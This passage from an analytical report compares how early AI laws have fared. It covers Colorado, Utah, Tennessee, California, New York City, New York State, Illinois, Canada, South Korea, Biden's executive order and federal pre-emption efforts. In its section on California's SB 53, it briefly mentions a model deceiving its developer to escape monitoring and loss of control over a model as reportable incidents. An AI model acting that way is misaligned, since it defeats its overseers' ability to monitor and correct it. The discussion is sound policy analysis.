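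But the ideas in Colorado's bill predated it. Since 2023 Senator James Maroney of Connecticut had brought together legislators from dozens of states, including Rodriguez, to work out a common approach to AI, with help from the Future of Privacy Forum. A Connecticut task force also met over the winter. Maroney's bill, published in February 2024, had the same division between developers and deployers and the same duty of reasonable care as Colorado's. The Connecticut Senate passed it by 32 votes to 4 on 24 April, the day the Colorado committee replaced the text of its own bill. Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, and Maroney's bill died without a vote in the Connecticut House. Counting from the publication of Connecticut's bill, Colorado's law took about twelve weeks, which is still quick, but the text had received more attention than the Colorado record alone suggests.

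Some of the faults critics found in the act look like the result of haste. The original text did not say how to divide liability, and it fit poorly with the notices that lenders and schools already had to send under federal law. Lawyers in those fields could have found these problems in a few weeks of hearings, and the 2026 act deals with them.

The dispute over reasonable care is different. Companies did not want to answer for discrimination they had not intended, and consumer groups thought this was the point of the law. The task force, the 2025 session and the special session all failed to resolve it. The EU took six years to prepare rules for many of the same uses of AI and still had to postpone them. The comparison isn't exact, because the EU kept most of its duties while Colorado dropped its central one, but it suggests that the subject is hard to regulate however long legislators spend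 on it.

Colorado also suffered from going first. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025 and Connecticut's failed again that year, so companies would have had to build compliance programmes for a single state with less than 2% of the US population. The act also became the obvious target for opponents of state AI laws. A federal proposal singled it out in July 2026, even after its repeal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Connecticut eventually passed a law, the CART Act. Its first duties began on 1 October 2026, including a requirement that employers disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

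The sponsors and consumer groups attribute the replacement to sustained pressure from the technology industry. The sponsors blamed the failure of the August 2025 deal on large technology companies, which would not accept the liability the sponsors proposed. The changes to the law support this explanation, because the legislature dropped the duties that would have cost companies the most and kept cheaper ones such as notices. Each delay also gave the industry another session in which to lobby.

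Industry pressure does not fully explain the replacement, however. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's federation of trade unions, testified against the bill in 2024, according to a hearing summary (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Weiser, a Democrat who would have enforced the act, wanted it delayed. Rodriguez sponsored the replacement, and Titone and Manny Rutinel, the act's two main House sponsors, co-sponsored it. They may only have taken the best deal they could get, but the near-unanimous votes for the replacement show how little support the original still had.

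Haste and industry pressure probably worked together. The sponsors had not won over the governor, the unions or the companies before the vote, so they had few allies afterwards, and the long wait before the start date left the law open to attack. Romano observed that large banks that have already paid to comply with a law have less reason to lobby against it. In Colorado few companies had paid much by 2026, no rejected applicant had used the right to appeal, and repeal would take away nothing that anyone already had. If Weiser grants the twelve months that the Chamber of Commerce is asking for, the new law will be in the same position throughout 2027.

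## How did other quick state laws compare with slower ones?

Colorado's act was one of several AI laws that states wrote in the first two years after ChatGPT, and most of the others have had fewer problems. Utah and Tennessee each passed one in under eleven weeks in early 2024, and both are still in force. California's legislature spent seven months on two laws against election deepfakes, and a federal judge then stopped both. New York City's law on hiring software and the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions were the slowest in the comparison, at about 20 months each, and neither has had much visible effect so far.

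In the table, drafting time ends with the governor's signature. The two slowest rules didn't need one, so their drafting time ends with the final vote.

| Rule | Subject | Drafting time | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, AI Policy Act | Telling customers that they are talking to AI | 48 days | In force, narrowed after a year |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Imitations of a person's voice | 71 days | In force |
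| California, AB 2655 and AB 2839 | Deceptive election content | 7 months | Stopped in federal court |
| California, SB 942 | Labels on AI-made images, video and sound | 8 months | In force, seven months later than planned |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Bias audits of hiring software | 20 months | In force, weakly enforced |
| California, privacy agency rules | Automated decisions about people | 20 months | Adopted, duties on automated decisions start in January 2027 |

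This comparison covers only a handful of prominent laws, most of them less than three years old. States passed 150 AI laws in 2025 alone, by Stanford's count, and the typical one attracts neither a lawsuit nor a mention in a law firm's newsletter, so the prominent ones probably run into more trouble than the rest. States also copy from one another, so two similar laws are not independent tests. But even a small sample can refute a sweeping claim, such as the title of *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed. Here's the Autopsy* (2026), a commentary from The Persuasion Lab reposted by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers won one of the California cases. The title fits the election laws, but not Utah's or Tennessee's.

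### Utah's expiry date

Utah's legislature published Senate Bill 149 on 25 January 2024, and the governor signed it on 13 March. The bill's history (Utah Legislature, *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2024) lists no vote against it in either chamber. The House spent less than seven minutes on the final reading.

The act made businesses responsible for what their AI does, so a company whose chatbot deceives a customer cannot defend itself by blaming the chatbot. A business also had to tell customers who asked that they were talking to generative AI, and members of licensed occupations had to say so at the start. The maximum fine was $2,500 per violation. The act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "learning laboratory" where companies can test products under temporary relief from some state rules.

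The sunset clause in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) applied only to the chapter on the office and the laboratory, which was set to expire on 1 May 2025. The disclosure duties were in another part of the state code and had no expiry date. The clause can seem broader than it was because the expiring chapter is called the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, and lawyers use the same name for the whole bill.

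In March 2025 the Utah legislature moved the chapter's expiry date from 1 May 2025 to 1 July 2027. New Utah laws were not due to take effect until 7 May that year, so the legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) let the extension start on the governor's signature if two-thirds of each chamber voted for it.

The legislators also narrowed the disclosure duties that session, although no deadline forced them to. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) requires a customer to make a "clear and unambiguous request" before a business has to disclose that it is using AI. Licensed professionals now have to volunteer this only in a high-risk interaction, for example when the AI collects health data or gives advice that someone might use for a major decision. A company whose chatbot identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation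 is safe from enforcement of these duties.

Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored both laws, said the original wording was too broad, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025). It covered many businesses whose use of AI was unlikely to do consumers much harm. The firm gives the example of routine appointment reminders, which the new definition excludes because they do not simulate a conversation.

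This change was substantive, and it corrected a fault that a longer session might have caught. It was also made quickly and easily, as Collingridge recommended. The expiry date may have helped, since it brought the sponsor, Cullimore, back to the subject within a year, and one of the two 2025 bills extended the chapter and rewrote the disclosure duties. But he might have fixed the duties anyway.

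The legislature changed the laboratory again in 2026. Companies can now ask for a joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and another agency clarify how an existing law applies to a product. The current text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) also lets them extend a test twice, for a maximum of three years instead of two.

Utah's rule against blaming the AI fits the systems of 2026 best, because it applies to acts as well as statements. A shop whose AI agent cheats a customer cannot avoid liability by blaming the agent, provided the agent's software is designed to simulate conversation. The disclosure duties are less useful for agents, which may do a lot without talking to anyone. The legislature passed a separate law for therapy-style chatbots. According to Gluck (2025), *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, it forbids suppliers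 to sell what users tell the chatbots, with some exceptions, and requires a chatbot to disclose before a user's first conversation that it is not human.

### Tennessee's voice law

Tennessee's ELVIS Act became law on 21 March 2024. RIAA (2024), the trade body of the American recording industry, dates the bill's introduction to 10 January, which gives a drafting time of 71 days. DataGuidance's *Tennessee* dates the bill's arrival in the House to 24 January, and counting from then would cut the drafting time to 57 days.

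The act is short because it amends an older law. Tennessee had protected people's names, photographs and likenesses against commercial misuse since 1984, and Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) added their voices. The text never mentions artificial intelligence, but its definition of voice covers any sound that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether real or simulated. Anyone who knowingly publishes such a voice without permission can be sued, as can anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness.

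The act took effect on schedule in July 2024. In November 2025 the estate of Johnny Cash sued Coca-Cola under it, alleging that the company had hired a tribute singer to imitate him in a television advert. Coca-Cola denies this and argues, among other defences, that the First Amendment bars the claims and that federal law pre-empts the state ones, as Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit* reports. The two sides are arguing over the act's 2024 definition of a voice. The case involves a human singer, so a law that politicians promoted as protection from AI has also proved useful in a dispute that doesn't involve AI.

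New technology can't easily make a law about voices outdated, because the law applies however the imitation was made. The clause on tools may age less well. It covers software for producing "a particular, identifiable individual's" voice, and the maker of a general service that can copy anyone from a short recording could argue that its product isn't designed to copy any particular person. If courts agree, the law would apply to people who publish cloned voices but not to the most popular tools for making them.

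### California's election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a video maker known as Mr Reagan, posted a parody advert in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her campaign. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said that such videos should be illegal. On 17 September he signed two bills that legislators had introduced that February. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing such content and allowed anyone who received it to sue for damages. AB 2839 took effect immediately, seven weeks before the presidential election.

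Kohls sued the same day, and the social network X, the video site Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee brought their own cases. Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 on 2 October, 15 days after the signing, and issued final rulings against both laws in August 2025.

The platform law lost because it conflicted with an older federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. In his *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez held that Section 230 pre-empts the California law, and he permanently barred the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble. The state also agreed not to enforce it against any other online service that Section 230 protects. Since the law applied only to online platforms,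 the state had no one left to enforce it against. Mendez did not need to decide whether the law violated free speech.

Mendez did decide that question for AB 2839, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. When a law restricts speech because of its subject, American courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Mendez found that AB 2839 applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates, election officials and voting machines. He also found that it treated viewpoints differently, because it punished a fake that could harm a candidate but not one that could help, and treated speakers differently, because candidates could post deepfakes of themselves if they added a disclaimer.

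California replied that AB 2839 resembled the long-accepted bans on defamation and fraud. Mendez disagreed because the law covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to a candidate's electoral prospects. Defamation law compensates for damage to a reputation, and fraud requires a victim who relied on the falsehood and suffered for it. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason, but held that the state had not chosen the least restrictive means and that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

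With more time, a careful drafter would probably have noticed that the law allowed flattering fakes, and might have exempted satire outright, as the Tennessee act does, instead of requiring a disclaimer. But any law that made platforms police political falsehoods, or banned those falsehoods by subject, would still have had to survive Section 230 and strict scrutiny. Seven months was also not especially short for a state bill, and another year probably would not have helped much, because the constitution makes what the legislature attempted very difficult.

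### A label law that waited for Europe

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, dates from the same session. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) enters into force*, the bill was introduced on 17 January 2024 and passed on 29 August. Newsom signed it in September. It applies to companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered an image, video or recording, and they must support both visible labels and hidden ones that software can read.

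The duties in California's AI Transparency Act were due to start on 1 January 2026. Eleven weeks before then, Newsom signed AB 853, which delayed them to 2 August and added duties for large online platforms from 2027, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). According to LexBlog, the delay was meant to match the EU AI Act, whose labelling duties were due to begin on the same day. The dates matched until July 2026, when the EU gave systems already on the market until December. California kept its revised date, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

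The amendment, AB 853, changed the date and extended the law without weakening it. The 2024 text placed its duties on the companies that make generative AI, but a label is of little use if the site where people see the picture removes or ignores it. AB 853 also covers those sites, businesses that distribute other companies' AI systems, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. Neither version requires labels on AI-written text, for which no reliable marking method existed in 2024.

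### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT and 20 months after the bill's introduction. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish the results and notify the candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection took another 17 months to finish the rules, and enforcement started in July 2023, six months late.

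The audit is mostly one calculation:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. The ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

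The department's rules also made the law easy to avoid. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached. An employer can decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters make the final decision, and it does not have to disclose this to anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues, from Cornell University and other institutions, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether each of the other employers ignored the law or used no covered tool. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" and blame the discretion that the law leaves to employers. In another 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed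 16 auditors and other specialists, who described trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and uncertainty about who counted as an independent auditor.

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city department. The audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 possible cases among the same companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) also reports these figures.

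The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right office. Complaints were also a poor basis for enforcement because, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often do not know that software screened them. The comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and the city promised to improve.

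Local Law 144's text has survived five years intact, but the law works poorly in practice. Its definition of a covered tool includes any machine-learning system that produces a score, classification or recommendation, so it covers a language model that ranks CVs. It may not cover a recruiter's use of a chatbot to summarise the same CVs, because a summary is not obviously any of these. Long deliberation did not prevent these faults, and some of them came from the 17 months of rule-writing.

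### California's privacy agency

California voters created a privacy agency in November 2020 and told it to write rules on automated decisions. The agency published its first draft in November 2023, and its board adopted the final version in July 2025. A business that uses software to make a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These duties start in January 2027, more than six years after the vote.

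Earlier drafts of the rules would also have let people opt out when companies profiled them for targeted advertising, monitored them at work or in public places, or used their data to train certain AI systems. The agency dropped these rights, removed insurance from the list of significant decisions, and deleted references to artificial intelligence. Most importantly, the drafts covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, while the final rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces one.

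The agency's estimate of the whole package's first-year costs fell from about $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion. The package also includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Business groups had attacked the earlier drafts, and Newsom had warned the agency about the costs in an April 2025 letter.

California's automated-decision rules do not cover a loan decision if a bank's loan officer seriously reviews the credit score before deciding, but Colorado's replacement law covers the same decision if the score had more than a trivial influence. Slow rulemaking in California and New York City produced narrow definitions before enforcement began, while Utah's legislature narrowed its law a year after passing it. The longer procedure spared companies from preparing for duties that regulators later withdrew, but it did not preserve the more ambitious version of the rules.

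### What an extra year changed in California

California also comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the most powerful AI models. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He then set up a working group of academics, which issued its final report in June 2025. He signed the second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
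|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | For the strictest duties, company revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None |
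| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. According to Mintz (2025), he was also worried about innovation, strict enforcement and the burden on California's leading AI companies. The compute threshold nevertheless did not change during the year, remaining at ten times the EU's figure.

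The money test changed, probably for the better. The earlier test, in SB 1047, used the market price of cloud computing when training began, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That price tends to fall. At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, 10^26 operations would take about 82 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $163 million, and SB 1047 would have applied. Below about $1.22 per chip-hour, the cost would be under $100 million, and the bill would not have covered an equally powerful model.

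Wiener's rewritten bill at first had no dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislature added the revenue test later. Better chips do not reduce a company's revenue, but a well-funded start-up with little income can train a very powerful model and avoid the strictest duties.

The liability terms changed most. Under SB 1047, the state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and whose model then caused mass casualties or comparable damage. SB 53 contains no such duty. Instead, a company is liable for failing to publish, report or keep its own promises. The penalties also shrank, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a $100 million training run, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which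 is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to its strictest duties.

In a later analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it sought to implement the working group's recommendations. The group had emphasised transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in the law. The group also saw value in outside assessment, but the law does not include the earlier bill's audit requirement. The extra year produced a bill that was better supported but much weaker, and the record does not show how much of the weakening came from the experts and how much from the governor's known objections.

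SB 53 is also hard to rank by speed. Wiener introduced it in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and added the safety framework only in July, after the expert report. Its central duties were therefore public for about 12 weeks before Newsom signed them, slightly less time than China's Interim Measures and much less than SB 1047, which was public for nearly eight months. SB 53 counts as slow because most of the thinking behind it went into the failed SB 1047 and the expert report, before anyone wrote the final text.

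California's SB 53 took effect on schedule in January 2026, and on one point it fits the year's events better than the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, so this duty doesn't depend on whether an unreleased model counts as being on the market. The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, may not qualify.

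The law directs the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which Lawfare describes as a way to avoid constantly catching up with the technology. The legislature still has to pass any change.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill closer to SB 1047, on 12 June 2025, about three months after its introduction. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

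By then California had its law, and Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the compromise took much of California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the state's financial regulator can write further rules. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the governor's first proposal "a complete rewrite", though legislators then won back some of what she had cut.

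Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the agreed changes on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York and Colorado both rewrote their acts before they took effect, but Hochul had settled the new terms before she signed, while Colorado's governor signed first and asked for changes afterwards. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed amendments a few weeks later. The New York rewrite is therefore better understood as the end of the drafting than as a sign that the law was ageing. It also let a quickly written bill benefit from California's two years of argument.

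Illinois copied both states' laws and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July). The fines match New York's. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require such an audit of large AI developers.

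California dropped that audit from its bill, along with other provisions, after the 2024 veto, and Illinois made it law 21 months later. Most of the Illinois act applies from 1 January 2027, but the audits are not compulsory until 1 January 2028. The legislature therefore has its whole 2027 session to change the audit rule before any developer has to hire an auditor.

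## What besides haste could explain which rules lasted?

New York and Illinois copied a California law that had replaced a vetoed bill. Comparisons of laws can easily miss vetoed and abandoned bills, which can make slow drafting look better or worse than it is. Laws also differ in legal form, in the opposition they meet, and in how much work they leave for others after the vote. These differences explain the clearest successes and failures at least as well as drafting time does, although there are too few rules to separate the causes cleanly.

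### Slow bills that never became law

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was part of Bill C-27, which otherwise dealt with privacy. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, keep records and disclose key information. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

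A parliamentary committee began studying the bill in April 2023. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) reports that the committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs. The government offered amendments that November to make the bill more specific, but the committee never finished its work. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, ending the session. Prorogation ends every pending bill, according to the law firm Blakes, and a government that wants to revive one must start again with three readings in each chamber.

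AIDA spent nearly 31 months in Parliament, but it is not a clear example of slow drafting, because a government can write a bill hastily and then debate it for years. According to an article on Mondaq, the government held no significant consultation with industry or civil society before adding AIDA to the privacy package. Attard-Frost cites government records showing that officials developed it mostly behind closed doors with selected industry representatives. The 137 witnesses appeared only after the government had committed itself to a text, and the Canadian Labour Congress, a union federation, advised rethinking the whole bill.

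Attard-Frost expected the Conservatives to win the next election and take a lighter approach to AI. The Liberals won in April 2025 and still haven't revived AIDA. In June 2026 they returned to the privacy half of the old package with a bill that sets higher standards for handling children's data (CP24, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion*, 2026). They released their AI strategy the same month, and critics think it is too weak, according to McLauchlan's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (2026). The prorogation explains when AIDA failed, but the Liberals' decision not to bring back their own bill suggests that it had lost support well before then.

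The UK government has not published an AI bill. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, repeated the commitment on 26 July 2024 (PoliticsHome, *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill*, 2025). By January 2026 it was unclear when a bill would come, "if at all", according to Hersey (*The UK has everything it needs to regulate AI. So will it?*, 2026). When asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords in July 2026, a minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the government declined to support a backbench bill banning the development of superintelligent AI, but it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

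A comparison of how AI laws have aged leaves out both countries, because neither has a law to compare. This makes slow drafting look better than it should. A bill that passes after years of scrutiny has usually gained supporters, while bills that gained too few never became laws and so aren't counted. The EU's AI Liability Directive is also missing from the comparison. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI, and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. China's general AI law has also become a lower priority in the legislature's plans.

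Quick bills fail too, so the bias runs both ways. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Connecticut's 2024 bill failed, and either might have aged badly as law. But those failures caused shorter delays. Scott Wiener introduced his next bill less than four months after the veto, whereas Canada still has no general AI law more than four years after its government proposed one, AIDA. Utah passed its AI act and put it into force while AIDA was in committee. An early law that legislators must later narrow can still be better than none, depending on how much harm it does in the meantime.

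### South Korea's slow law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the Framework Act, is an example of a slow national effort that succeeded. Legislators introduced the first version in July 2020. In 2024 the National Assembly merged 19 bills with support from both main parties and passed the result on 26 December, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The merged text took a month to go from committee approval to the final vote, but by then the Assembly had been discussing the subject for more than four years.

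Most of the act promotes the AI industry. Lawmakers put that share at 80% to 90%, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The rest requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, label generated content, and manage the risks of high-impact systems. Developers of the largest models must also take safety measures.

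The Assembly left the details to a government decree. The science ministry promised a draft by the end of June 2025 and published one on 8 September. In December it refused to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The act and the decree took effect together on 22 January 2026. For at least a year the ministry will neither investigate nor fine companies, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations (US Commercial Service, *South Korea AI Basic Act*).

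Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry used the September draft to narrow the law. The ministry could have added new uses to the list of high-impact AI but added none. It set the compute threshold for the largest models at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and excused many businesses that use AI from separate measures if the developer had already met its duties. Even without the suspension, the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which Min rightly says would not trouble a large company.

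So far, the Assembly has amended the act mainly to promote AI further. It passed the first amendment, which combined nine bills, on 30 December 2025, 23 days before the act took effect, according to MLex (2025). The amendment tells public bodies to give AI products priority when they buy, and shields officials who buy a faulty one from liability unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. It also provides for a start-up fund and help for people who have trouble using AI, Digital Today reports. The government revised the decree to match in July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). Another amendment, in October, requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data.

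Four years of discussion did not settle what "high-impact" AI means. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions by September 2026, 117 of them about that definition and 212 about transparency. Under the transparency rules, companies may mark AI-generated content with a watermark that people can't see, but must then also tell them in words or speech. A law professor it quotes wants the criteria for high-impact AI in binding law instead of ministry guidance.

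The ministry is revising that guidance and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). In early December the government had not yet decided whether to extend the suspension of fines beyond 22 January, so companies might face fines before they know whether the strictest duties apply to them. Any larger change will probably come as an amendment. On 6 November the presidential AI strategy committee decided that the government should revise the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence, which the act excludes, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026).

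The Korean act took effect on time and has kept its duties, but the ministry has not enforced them in ordinary cases, so the act has been tested less than China's 90-day measures.

### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT appeared. An executive order directs the federal government without a vote in Congress. This one used a Cold War law on defence production to require companies to report their plans and safety tests if they were training models with more than 10^26 operations. It also gave federal agencies more than 100 other tasks, many with deadlines of less than a year. The White House had confirmed in July that it was preparing an order, but did not publish a draft.

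The Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in a document that revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda.

Slower drafting would almost certainly not have saved Biden's 2023 AI order. A president can revoke a predecessor's order, however good, by signing another one. The document that revoked it also revoked an order on racial equity that had been in force for exactly four years, yet Trump left in place for six months an order on AI data centres that Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Biden had kept Trump's December 2020 order on how federal agencies should use AI. The new president's view of the content seems to have mattered far more than an order's age or how carefully it was drafted.

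A statute would have been harder to remove than Biden's order, which a successor could easily revoke. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of a defence bill at the start of 2021, and the act has survived two changes of president. But it coordinates research and puts no safety duties on AI companies. Congress has never passed a general law with duties like those in Biden's order, so the realistic alternative to the order in 2023 was probably no federal rule at all.

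Some of Biden's work also survived without the order. The government's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California used the same 10^26 figure in SB 53, and South Korea used it in its decree. But the Commerce Department, which had proposed a detailed rule on company reports in September 2024, had not finished it when Trump took office.

South Korea's AI law survived a change of government more turbulent than the one in the United States at almost the same time. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. His opponent Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025 and kept the act. Repealing it would have required a vote in the Assembly, and Lee's party had little reason to want one because it had held the majority that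 passed the act. The Korean law was protected by both its status as a statute and its broad support, and Biden's order had neither.

### Federal pressure on the states

US state laws face a threat from Congress, which can override them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders tried again that November. They failed to get the language into the annual defence bill.

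President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the commerce secretary 90 days to list the most burdensome of those laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade Congress or a court. Its best-known attempt in court is the xAI case against Colorado, in which no judge has ruled on the merits.

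The order did not stop New York, Illinois, Connecticut and Colorado from passing or completing AI laws. But legislators may have quietly dropped other bills to avoid a fight with Washington, which would be hard to detect from outside.

House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more serious proposal in June 2026. Their draft would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). An AI safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

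That scope would have little to do with how carefully a state wrote its law. California's SB 53 followed an expert report and a year of argument, but it regulates developers directly and would be among the laws most at risk. Utah's chatbot disclosure law and Tennessee's voice protection law each took less than eleven weeks, and they would probably be safer because both mostly concern what people do with finished AI systems. If Congress passed such a bill, the quick laws would seem to have lasted better than the slow ones.

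Congress had not passed a general pre-emption of state AI laws by early December 2026. California's platform law on election deepfakes is the only state AI law in this comparison to have lost in court to a federal statute, and that statute dates from 1996. News From The States reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that by September Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI before the midterm elections, except perhaps on electricity costs. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the new Congress wants to regulate AI but any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers a light touch.

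### Competitiveness and lobbying in Brussels

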